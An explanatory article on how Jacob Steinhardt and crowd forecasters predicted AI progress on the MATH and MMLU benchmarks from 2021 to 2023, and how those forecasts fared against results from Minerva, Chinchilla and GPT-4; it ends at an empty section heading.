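# Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts of AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021–2023

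## What did Steinhardt and the hired forecasters expect in 2021?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored two tests of language models: MATH, a set of high-school competition mathematics problems, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In 2021 his research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how well AI systems would do on these and two other tests over the next four years. That August he published the early forecasts and described how they differed from what he had expected. He first put numbers on his own expectations in July 2022, when he published forecasts for June 2023, and he graded those forecasts in August 2023.

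The case is interesting partly because machine-learning researchers seldom register predictions. *Language models surprised us* (2023), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, notes this and reports finding no other researcher who had forecast results on these two benchmarks.

### The two benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which lets researchers compare models. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from competitions for American high-school students, with 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. Two yellows make one pair, and two marbles of different colours make six more, so the answer is 7. The model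 must produce this answer itself, because the problems aren't multiple choice. A program then compares the model's final answer with the official one, ignoring differences in format, such as 0.5 and 1/2. There is no partial credit, and nobody checks the working. The score, or accuracy, is the percentage of test problems with a correct final answer.

The best model in the 2021 paper, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, solved 6.9% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. The problems are hard for people too. Six university students each had an hour to try 20 of them without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

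Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that bigger models would change this. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that, on their extrapolation, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. GPT-3, among the largest models of the day, had 175 billion (1.75 × 10¹¹). They also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. They concluded that progress would probably need new algorithms. Steinhardt co-authored the paper, so it is fair evidence of how his group saw the problem in March 2021. It is weaker evidence of what he expected by any given year, because the extrapolation covered only gains from size, and he and his co-authors did not predict when better algorithms would arrive.

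MMLU is a multiple-choice test, some months older than MATH. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered its 15,908 questions from practice exams and similar material for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Some questions are at school level and others at professional licensing level. One medical question describes a 33-year-old man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several bleeding vessels. The examinee must say which of four vessels they damaged. A model such as GPT-3 gives a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

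MMLU, like MATH, is scored by the percentage of questions answered correctly, but random guessing earns 25% on MMLU and next to nothing on MATH. Untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile human score for each exam where they could find one and made an educated guess for the rest.

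### The contest and its rules

Hypermind's forecasters predicted the highest eligible accuracy that anyone would have reported on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in videos, and a version of the image-recognition test CIFAR-10 in which an adversary alters the pictures to cause mistakes. The other two questions were about how much computing power countries and organisations would use. Each of the six questions carried $5,000 in prizes, with more of the money on the later years. Entries stayed open until the end of September 2021, and between 60 and 70 people took part.

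Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, reprinted the rules for which models counted. On MATH, a model could write out its working before answering, and its makers could train it on anything except the test problems. A published paper or an official announcement from an industry laboratory was enough, even if the model was not released. Steinhardt would settle ambiguous cases. The rules for MMLU were stricter, and the public forecasting site Metaculus later copied them word for word in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. No model counted if its makers had trained it specifically on MMLU data, and a public leaderboard settled doubtful cases.

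The tighter rule helps to settle a disagreement about where MMLU scores stood when the contest opened. Planned Obsolescence puts the 2021 level at 44%, which was GPT-3's score with only a handful of example questions in its prompt. The leaderboard that Steinhardt reproduced in 2022 also lists a fine-tuned GPT-3, one with further training for the task, at 53.9%, and UnifiedQA, a model from the research institute AI2, at 48.9%. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on other question-answering datasets, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on MMLU with no further tuning.

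UnifiedQA therefore fits the contest's terms, and it beats the 44%. GPT-3's 53.9% would qualify only if the model's extra training had left out MMLU's own questions. That seems doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues used some of those questions to fine-tune smaller models. One contestant, Eli Lifland, wrote in September 2021 that the record was 49.8%, which looks like 48.9% with two digits swapped. The most likely starting point is therefore UnifiedQA's 48.9%. The choice of starting point affects how bold the crowd's forecast looks. Its estimate for June 2022 was 57.1%, which is about 8 points above UnifiedQA's score, 13 above the lowest candidate and 3 above the highest.

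### Forecasts as probability distributions

Each contestant spread 100% of probability over the possible scores instead of submitting a single number, which gives a judge much more information.

A forecaster predicting the MATH record on some future date might put 5% of her probability below a score of 10%, 50% below 20%, and 95% below 40%. Those scores are her 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. The range from 10% to 40% contains 90% of her probability, so it is her 90% credible interval. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of such intervals will contain the result over many questions. A single miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten. It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster who says 70% from a slightly worse one who says 60%.

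Forecasting platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The simplest example is a quadratic penalty. When a forecaster reports a probability p that the record will pass 15%, her penalty is (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it does not. If she believes the chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives her an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. If the penalties were 1 − p and p instead, her average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so she would do better by overstating her confidence.

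### What the crowd predicted

On MATH the crowd's central estimates ran as follows.

| Date | MATH accuracy | Rise on the line above |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual) | 6.9% | |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 5.8 points |
| June 2023 | 21% | 8.3 points |
| June 2024 | 31% | 10 points |
| June 2025 | 52% | 21 points |

Each figure is about 1.5 to 1.8 times the one before it, so the forecasters expected nearly steady exponential growth from a very low base. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. For the same date, they expected 73.0% on the video test and 70.4% on the altered images.

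### What Steinhardt said of his own expectations

In his August 2021 post, Steinhardt wrote that the forecasters projected faster progress than he would have expected in both mathematics and the broad specialised knowledge that MMLU tests. The MATH forecast surprised him most. He had thought the benchmark would be "quite hard for ML models in the near future", but the forecasters predicted a score above 50% by 2025. "This was a big update for me," he wrote. He said he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved half the problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%.

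He then extrapolated the crowd's trend and found it consistent with 80% by 2028 or so. "This still just seems wild to me," he said, and he was curious how the forecasters were reasoning. The extrapolation was mild, since going from 52% in 2025 to 80% in 2028 takes a little over 9 points a year, less than half of what the crowd expected in the final year of the contest. He later recalled that when the group released MATH, at least one person had called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, and that he had been somewhat worried about this himself.

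Steinhardt gave no numerical forecast in 2021, neither a median for any date nor an interval, so his expectations can't be scored or checked for calibration. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he similarly distinguished the informal hallway conversations behind his early impression of expert opinion from the formal, quantitative predictions that experts made later.

Steinhardt's remarks show that before he saw the forecasts, he expected a lower MATH score than the crowd did, though not by how much. The crowd forecast 52% for June 2025. His expectation was further off than theirs, because the actual score was well above 52%. A Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the date of the crowd's forecast.

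Steinhardt's most pointed remarks were about 2025, but he also called the projected progress as a whole faster than he would have expected. It is therefore reasonable to infer that he expected less than the crowd for June 2022 too, and Planned Obsolescence says that he did worse than the forecasters in 2021. But he cannot have been much worse on MATH. The record score could not fall, so his expectation for June 2022 must have been between the existing 6.9% and the crowd's 12.7%, a gap of less than 6 points. The actual result was 50.3%, so he and the crowd were both far too low, and the difference between them was small by comparison.

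After reading the forecasts, Steinhardt said he expected more progress over the next four years than he had before. He did not say how much more, and his use of the word "wild" suggests he had not fully adopted the forecasters' view. The claim that his expectations were less accurate than theirs is therefore safest for the views he held before he saw the forecasts.

### Lifland's reply

Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, thought that Steinhardt had moved too far. On 26 September 2021, posting as elifland on the discussion site LessWrong, he shared his own contest entries under the title *My Hypermind Arising Intelligence Forecasts and Reflections*. His forecasts were also below the crowd's on every question about the speed of progress. He called MATH "an extremely challenging dataset" and was sceptical of the crowd's figure for 2025. On MMLU he was closer to the crowd but still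 more pessimistic. He also doubted that the computing power used in the largest experiments could keep doubling about every three and a half months, because he thought companies would reach the limits of what they could spend.

His objection to Steinhardt was that the contest was, as far as he could tell, open to anyone, so its average deserved less deference than Steinhardt gave it. He had other complaints about the contest. Contestants were competing for a fixed pot of money, which gave them a reason to keep their arguments to themselves, and almost nobody explained a forecast on the question pages. (Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution he could enter, so he asked readers to look mainly at his medians.)

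The point about open entry is fair, especially since the question pages gave no reasons for the forecasts, so Steinhardt was revising his view towards a number whose reasoning he could not inspect. But that only means the crowd might have been unreliable. Lifland had little evidence that its forecasts were too high besides the difficulty of the problems, which had also kept Steinhardt's expectations low. On MATH, Steinhardt moved in the right direction by deferring to the crowd.

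## How far off were the 2021 expectations by June 2022?

Steinhardt graded the first round of forecasts in July 2022. The crowd's forecasts were far too low on MATH, clearly too low on MMLU, and close on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Crowd's central estimate | Actual record, 30 June 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
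| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

On MATH, the crowd had expected a rise of 5.8 points, but the actual rise was 43.4, more than seven times as large. It had not expected a score that high until about 2025. On MMLU, the record rose by 18.6 points from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, compared with an expected rise of 8.2.

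Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of them about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, which tend to improve together, so two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they would be if the questions were independent, and the size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence than the number of misses.

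Progress fell short of the forecast only on the altered-image benchmark, by 3.8 points. The result was somewhat in the tail of the crowd's distribution but still inside the 90% interval. Steinhardt found the shortfall somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety, though a gap of this size on one benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

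### The models behind the two surprises

The MMLU record came from Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind announced in March 2022. Developers had mostly been spending extra computing power on bigger models while keeping the amount of training text about the same. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best balance, and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla with the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times as much training text. Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that its score had already beaten the crowd's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023.

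Google's Minerva set the MATH record. Google built it by further training PaLM, a general language model, on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva* that developers often strip out mathematical notation when they clean training text, but Google kept it. For each test problem, Google showed the model several worked examples so that it would write out its own steps, had it produce many solutions, and counted the most common final answer. This voting helps because correct solutions agree, while wrong ones tend to scatter over many answers. Voting added almost 17 points, according to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, so Minerva would have scored about 33% without it, still far above the crowd's estimate.

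Minerva reached some of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, and the contest's rules counted them. They account for little of the jump, because Dyer and Gur-Ari put the rate of such answers below 8% for a smaller version of the model.

Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, far fewer than the 10³⁵ that Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated would be needed to score 40% on MATH. They were right that progress would need better methods, but those methods arrived much sooner than the crowd expected.

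### What if Google had waited a day?

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. Steinhardt said he had been told that this was a coincidence. The best score published before then was still 6.9%, according to Dyer and Gur-Ari, so the record had not moved since March 2021. (Another system had reported 81% earlier in 2022, but it could use programming libraries and apparently skipped the geometry questions. Steinhardt did not treat it as the record.)

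If Google had waited until 1 July to publish Minerva, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% on MATH would have been 5.8 points too high, and Steinhardt's lower expectation would have been closer.

The MATH result for June 2022 is therefore weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. But the crowd would still have underestimated progress if the result had come a day later. A score of 50.3% on 1 July 2022 would have been far above the 21% the crowd expected for June 2023, and above the 31% it expected for June 2024.

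Progress on MATH also came in one jump, with no gain for almost 16 months and then a gain of 43 points in a day. A forecaster who foresaw this pattern would have put a lot of probability near 7% and spread the rest over much higher scores. The AI researcher Owain Evans argued for a wider spread in a comment on Steinhardt's results. He noted that few people had tried MATH by 2021 and that scores on new benchmarks can rise very fast. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought that even a score of 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that this was hindsight.

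Gopher had already passed the crowd's June 2022 forecast for MMLU in December 2021, when it scored 60.0%, as DeepMind noted in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Chinchilla scored 67.5% three months before the deadline. If Chinchilla had missed the deadline, the forecast would still have been too low, but only by about 3 points.

### Steinhardt's admission

Steinhardt wrote that the crowd's forecasts were "better than my personal predictions". Both he and the crowd had expected too little progress, and he had expected even less than the crowd. In 2021 he had doubted that the top of his range for 2025 would include 50% on MATH, a score Minerva reached three years early.

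Steinhardt called his 2021 remarks a "(somewhat)" preregistered prediction. They covered mathematics and specialised knowledge, so they can be used to compare him with the crowd on MATH and MMLU, where he did worse, but not on the video test or the altered images. His loss on MATH in June 2022 depended on a single day in the timing of Minerva's release, but his loss on MMLU did not. The crowd's higher MATH forecasts for later years were also closer to what happened than his own expectations. His admission is therefore correct even if that timing was lucky for the crowd.

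### Would other researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have been even more wrong than he was. He had expected less progress than the crowd, but he believed that he generally expected more than the median researcher. If so, that researcher's forecast would have been even further below the results.

The weak step is Steinhardt's belief about where he stood among his colleagues. He described himself as "somewhat more aggressive" than the median researcher, while some of his students thought "much more aggressive" was closer. These impressions come from one research group, and even if they are right about AI in general, they may not apply to a particular test. Steinhardt himself was roughly in this position, optimistic about AI overall but doubtful that language models would soon solve competition problems.

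Steinhardt's other evidence was the person who had called MATH pointless. A year later, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he wrote that experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress, and again called this evidence anecdotal.

Two surveys provide some firmer evidence about researchers in general, though on different questions. Planned Obsolescence describes how Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and mid-2022 when AI would reach various milestones. After the 2016 survey, language progressed faster than the experts had expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly. In mid-2022, they expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. The surveys support the view that researchers tended to underestimate language models. They can't show whether researchers would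 have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters on MATH or MMLU, because nobody asked both groups the same questions in 2021.

Steinhardt's claim is plausible but unproven. It also matters little for MATH in June 2022, because neither he nor other researchers could have gone much below the crowd's estimate. They had more room to go below its 2025 estimate of 52%.

### Excuses for the forecasters

Perhaps the forecasters did not try very hard, because the prizes were small. Steinhardt put the average payout at about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. The average payout for June 2022 was lower, because the contest reserved only $3,000 of its $30,000 for that year. Split evenly over six questions and 65 people, that is less than $8 per person per question.

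Another excuse is Hypermind's limit on the standard deviation (a measure of spread), which may have made some intervals narrower than the forecasters wanted. Lifland had complained about this in 2021, but on MATH he had not used all the spread that the interface allowed. He later said he would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several distributions, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

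The interface's limit on standard deviation mattered more on MMLU. Lifland wrote in his notes at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" He thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result if the interface had allowed a wider one, and that the same might be true of the crowd's interval. If so, the crowd would have missed one interval in four, which is unremarkable. But a wider interval would not have made the crowd's central estimate of 57.1% much more accurate.

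It is also possible that the forecasters lacked skill, or that their experience of forecasting geopolitics did not carry over to AI. Steinhardt replied that Lifland had a strong record and had still done worse on MATH than the crowd. (Steinhardt had illustrated this with the wrong chart. Lifland pointed out the mistake, but said that the correct one was hardly more flattering and that his forecast had been "quite poor".)

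Steinhardt's best reply was a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. He had paid them about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026, using a tool that did not limit the shape of their distribution. None of the three excuses applies to this forecast, yet it was still too cautious. Minerva's 50.3% was at about its 75th percentile, so Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a higher score by 2026. Because the record cannot fall, a consistent forecast could not have given a higher chance to passing that score by June 2022, and presumably Samotsvety would have given a much lower one.

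Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent evidence. But Nuño Sempere, another member, reported that forecasters on Metaculus were also very surprised by Minerva.

Finally, Steinhardt replied that the crowd had beaten him and would probably have beaten the median researcher, so it did not seem to lack any obvious specialist skill. This argument is less convincing, because the comparison with the median researcher is conjecture, and beating one expert who also missed badly shows only that his expertise had not helped him much.

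The excuses explain part of the MMLU miss and very little of the MATH miss. Well-paid specialists with a better tool also failed to predict the jump in MATH scores. Lifland attributed his miss to underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and to giving too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. At a workshop later that year, Steinhardt still described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted (*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, 2022).

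### Steinhardt's advice

Steinhardt concluded in July 2022 that researchers should register their forecasts before the results come in. He wrote that the best way for researchers, himself included, to "defend their honor" was to commit to predictions for the coming year. They could enter them on Metaculus, compete for money on Hypermind, or leave a comment on his post. He promised to publish his own forecasts, with his reasoning, a week later.

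## What numbers did Steinhardt give in July 2022, and how did he reach them?

Steinhardt registered his forecasts on 17 July 2022. His median forecast for the record accuracy on 30 June 2023 was 73% on MATH, up from Minerva's 50.3%, and 82% on MMLU, up from Chinchilla's 67.5%.

The forecasting took an hour of one research group meeting. The members listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down initial forecasts, discussed them and revised them. Steinhardt credited most of the ideas to five members, including Collin Burns, a co-author of both benchmarks. He said the exercise was easy to fit in, and he encouraged other research groups to try it.

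### MATH: extending the trend

The quickest estimate came from past scores. The MATH record had gone from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, which Steinhardt put at roughly 2.9 points a month. Another year at that pace would give 50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%. (The interval was closer to 16 months than 15, so the pace was really about 2.7 points a month, which gives 83%.)

He expected progress to slow from that pace, because large early gains on other benchmarks had usually been followed by slower ones. On one benchmark, the record rose from 67% to 86% within a month or two, then took four months to pass 90%. Steinhardt thought progress on MATH would slow less than it had on some benchmarks, because plenty of easy improvements remained. He guessed that it would be 60% as fast as before, which gives 71%.

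This estimate is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. The record had changed only once, so the trend was a line between two points. The 60% was also a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. A pace of 40% would have given 64%, and 80% would have given 78%.

### MATH: possible improvements

Steinhardt also listed the ways in which someone might improve on Minerva and estimated how much each could add.

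| Possible improvement | Estimated gain on MATH |
|---|---|
| A better way of choosing among the model's answers than majority vote | 8 points easy to imagine, up to 25 possible |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 points |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5 points easy to imagine, 10 possible |
| A better-trained version of PaLM, the model underlying Minerva | About 4 points, if anyone paid for it |
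| A larger model | A couple of points, if anyone built one |
| Better collection and encoding of web text | Perhaps a small gain |

Steinhardt had the most evidence for his estimate of the gain from choosing answers better. Minerva's record score came from a majority vote over 64 solutions per problem, and Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, found that generating more would have added little. But the right answer often did not get the most votes. A smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4% by voting over 256 solutions, yet for at least 68% of the problems, at least one solution reached the right answer by sound reasoning. Choosing perfectly would therefore have gained about 25 points, which is the source of Steinhardt's upper figure. Researchers still use majority voting as a baseline, and *When Does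 Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tests when further evidence should overrule a vote over 16 answers.

More training looked promising because Google had stopped early. It had collected 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text but trained the largest Minerva model on only 26 billion, less than one full pass. It trained the 62-billion-parameter version on 109 billion. Finding new text would be harder. Steinhardt's group estimated that the preprint server arXiv held about 20 billion tokens of mathematical writing, and Minerva's training set already included about that much from arXiv. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tried training on the benchmark's own training problems and saw no improvement.

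Chain-of-thought prompting uses worked examples to get a model to write out its steps. It had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8K, a set of easier math word problems, and by roughly 5 to 25 points on other tasks. Steinhardt thought developers could increase these gains by training models on written-out reasoning, or by prompting a model again to correct its mistakes.

Steinhardt based his estimate for a better-trained PaLM on the balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this balance as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Steinhardt noted that Minerva's mathematical text was 5% as large as PaLM's original training text, which implies that PaLM had trained on about 770 billion tokens, or only 1.4 per parameter. He judged that Chinchilla's way of training was worth about as much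 as making a PaLM-style model four times bigger. The largest Minerva was 8.7 times the size of the 62-billion-parameter version and scored 7 points higher on MATH. If each doubling adds the same amount, a fourfold increase adds between 4 and 5 points.

The main improvements add up to about 23 points, using the middle of each estimate and 8 points for choosing answers. Steinhardt did not assume that all of them would happen. He estimated that if Google or another large organisation tried to raise the score, the gain would have a 25th percentile of 14 points, a median of 21 and an 80th percentile of 28. Those gains would give scores of 64%, 71% and 78%.

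The median of 71% matches the trend estimate, but this is not strong confirmation. The same people made both estimates in the same hour, and their belief that easy improvements remained was also Steinhardt's reason for choosing 60% instead of a lower number.

His group also estimated that calculation errors caused about 30% of Minerva's mistakes, so fixing these would add around 15 points. A count by Lewkowycz and colleagues is roughly consistent. Among 201 problems that the smallest Minerva got wrong and the 62-billion-parameter version got right, 70 of the errors were in calculation and 82 were in reasoning. A calculator might fix some of the calculation errors, though it had added only 4 points for PaLM on GSM8K. A verifier, a second model trained to judge proposed solutions, had added 20 points for GPT-3 on GSM8K. Steinhardt doubted that anyone could easily build a good verifier for MATH,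 where the problems are more varied. The problems that Minerva still failed were also harder than the ones it had solved.

### MATH: the chance of no progress

All these gains depended on someone doing the work, and Steinhardt counted papers to estimate the chance that nobody would. He found six language models that had set records across a broad range of tasks since the start of 2019 (GPT-2, GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM), or about 1.7 a year. He treated their arrival as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate. At a rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), which is 18% for λ = 1.7. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for major papers aimed specifically at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none.

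If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. If every year without a new language model were also a year without a mathematics paper, the chance would be 18%. Steinhardt thought the true figure was between these. He also allowed for the possibility that developers might not test a new model on MATH, or might not use all of Minerva's methods. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress, meaning a gain of at most 5 points.

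The 18% estimate was probably too high, because the rate was not steady. Three of the six models had appeared in the previous twelve months. At three a year, the chance of a year without a new language model is 5%.

### The final MATH forecast

Steinhardt combined these estimates by intuition. He then raised his numbers after looking at the Metaculus community forecast, which had a median of 74% and a 25% chance of a score above 83%.

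| | Before adjusting to Metaculus | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 55% (12th percentile) | 55% (10th percentile) |
| 33rd percentile | 63% | 66% |
| Median | 71% | 73% |
| 80th percentile | 80% | 84% |
| 90th percentile | 89% | 90% |

The low end comes directly from the paper count, since a 12% chance of gaining 5 points or less puts the 12th percentile at about 55%.

Steinhardt also wrote that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. He did not say by how much, but this can't have raised his median much. Combining his estimate of the possible gains with the 12% chance of no progress gives a median of about 69%. He initially chose a median 2 points higher, and the trend estimate of 71% could explain that difference by itself. He then raised his median another 2 points towards the Metaculus community's median, two-thirds of the distance between them.

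Around the same time he registered a forecast for MATH in 2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. Eleven months earlier he had called a score of 80% by about 2028 "wild".

### The MMLU forecast

Steinhardt relied more on past progress for MMLU than for MATH, because more people had worked on MMLU and its scores had risen more steadily. He took 1.2 points a month as the usual pace, which matches the average gain between GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 and Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022. He thought the very fast early gains were over, so he expected a milder slowdown than on MATH. At 75% of the earlier pace, a year would add 1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points.

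He then noticed that the best existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla had the highest overall score, but on the science and mathematics subjects it scored 54.9%, while Minerva scored 75.0% with majority voting. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, and the overall score is an average over subjects. A model with Minerva's scores in those 19 and Chinchilla's in the rest would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and reach 74.2%. Without majority voting, Minerva scored 63.9% on these subjects, and the combined model would gain only 3 points.

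Nobody had built such a model. Chinchilla belonged to DeepMind and PaLM to Google, so at least one organisation would have had to train a new model. Steinhardt put the chance of this happening at about 65%. He expected further work on science and mathematics to add around 3 points. He also gave a 20% chance that retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant text before it answers, would advance significantly and be applied to MMLU.

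He treated 74.2% as the current level "in some sense". Easy improvements would add 5 points, giving 79.2%, while a year of slightly slowed progress would give 85%. If progress did not slow at all, the score would reach 89%. He leaned towards a median of 83%, then allowed an 18% chance that no record-setting language model would appear, which would probably leave the score between 67.5% and 74.2%. His final forecast had an 18th percentile of 74%, a 25th percentile of 77%, a median of 82% and a 75th percentile of 89%. The 75th percentile was just below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts, so he gave nearly a one-in-four chance that AI would match experts within a year.

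Starting from 74.2% seems to count some progress twice, because combining two existing models is one of the ways the record might rise over the year, and he added a full year of ordinary progress on top of it. But he also left out the time since Chinchilla's score, which was already more than three months old, so the trend had 15 months to run before June 2023, not 12. Fifteen months at the slower pace, starting from 67.5%, gives 81%, which is almost the same as his median, so the two shortcuts roughly cancelled out.

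### Other forecasts in July 2022

Steinhardt's forecasts were close to those on Metaculus and well above Hypermind's.

| Median for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Similar to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |

Steinhardt called Hypermind's figure for MMLU too low, because just combining Chinchilla and Minerva would beat it. He put the chance of a score below 72.5% at less than 18%. He disagreed less about MATH, where Hypermind's 64.1% was well within the range he considered plausible. Hypermind's contest stayed open until 14 August, four weeks after he published his criticism, so its forecasters had time to respond.

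For 2024 and 2025, he offered the Metaculus medians as a rough guide to what he would believe if he thought about it more. The medians were 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025 on MATH, and 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025 on MMLU. The 93% forecast interested him most, because it meant that a single model would match experts across a wide variety of written exams.

### How good was the method?

The forecast was a clear improvement on his 2021 remarks because he gave full distributions and showed the assumptions behind them, so readers could later check his reasoning as well as the result. On MATH, his 10th-to-90th percentile range was 35 points wide, although the score could only fall between 50.3% and 100%. Such a wide range was sensible after the failure of 2021, but a result inside it would be only weak evidence of his skill.

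Steinhardt used Metaculus's forecast to adjust his own on MATH, which makes the two harder to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with AI systems. When a model may have seen human forecasts, matching them doesn't show independent ability, because it could have copied them. The problem is limited in Steinhardt's case because he published his numbers from before the adjustment, and his median from then, 71%, is the better one to compare with the crowd's. He made no adjustment on MMLU because the forecasts already agreed.

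The Metaculus crowd forecasts that Steinhardt moved towards may also have been too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed an earlier set of forecasts commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy and found that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not AI progress overall. Steinhardt could not have known this in July 2022. If Metaculus had the same bias then, moving towards its forecasts corrected only part of his own tendency to underestimate progress.

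Steinhardt also judged ambiguous MATH results himself, and he admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve a forecast. He expected most cases to be clear. Doubtful MMLU cases went to a public leaderboard. But the MATH rules did not mention calculators, so he would have had to decide whether a record set with one counted towards his own forecast. He considered calculators a possible source of gains, and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if an industry laboratory published a paper focused on mathematics. Commenters on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* later disagreed about whether such a result would count. One argued that calculators defeat the purpose of many competition problems, because a short script can try a thousand possible answers. Another saw nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled them out.

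## How did the July 2022 forecasts turn out?

By 30 June 2023, the highest scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's median forecasts were 73% and 82%, so he was 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 points too low on MMLU. A year earlier, the crowd forecasts had missed by 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 points on MMLU.

Both records came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 itself achieved the MMLU score, with five example questions in the prompt. The MATH score came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 further training on mathematics and took a majority vote over many of its solutions to each problem.

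To find the percentile of a result, take the two nearest percentiles that Steinhardt stated and assume that he spread his probability evenly between them. On MATH, his 33rd percentile was 66% and his median was 73%. The result of 69.6% is 3.6 points into that 7-point gap, or 51% of the way, so its percentile is 33 + 0.51 × 17, or about 42. On MMLU, his median was 82% and his 75th percentile was 89%. The result is 63% of the way between them, which gives 50 + 0.63 × 25, or about 66. Steinhardt reported the 41st and 66th percentiles. (The small difference on MATH presumably comes from the smooth curve he used in place of straight lines.)

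A well-calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, so results at the 41st and 66th are unremarkable. But there are only two results, and they are not independent, because both records would have been lower if OpenAI had not released GPT-4 in time.

Steinhardt's late adjustment towards the Metaculus community's forecast did not help him on MATH. His earlier median of 71% was 1.4 points too high, and the result fell at about the 47th percentile of that earlier forecast.

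### The 78% score that did not count

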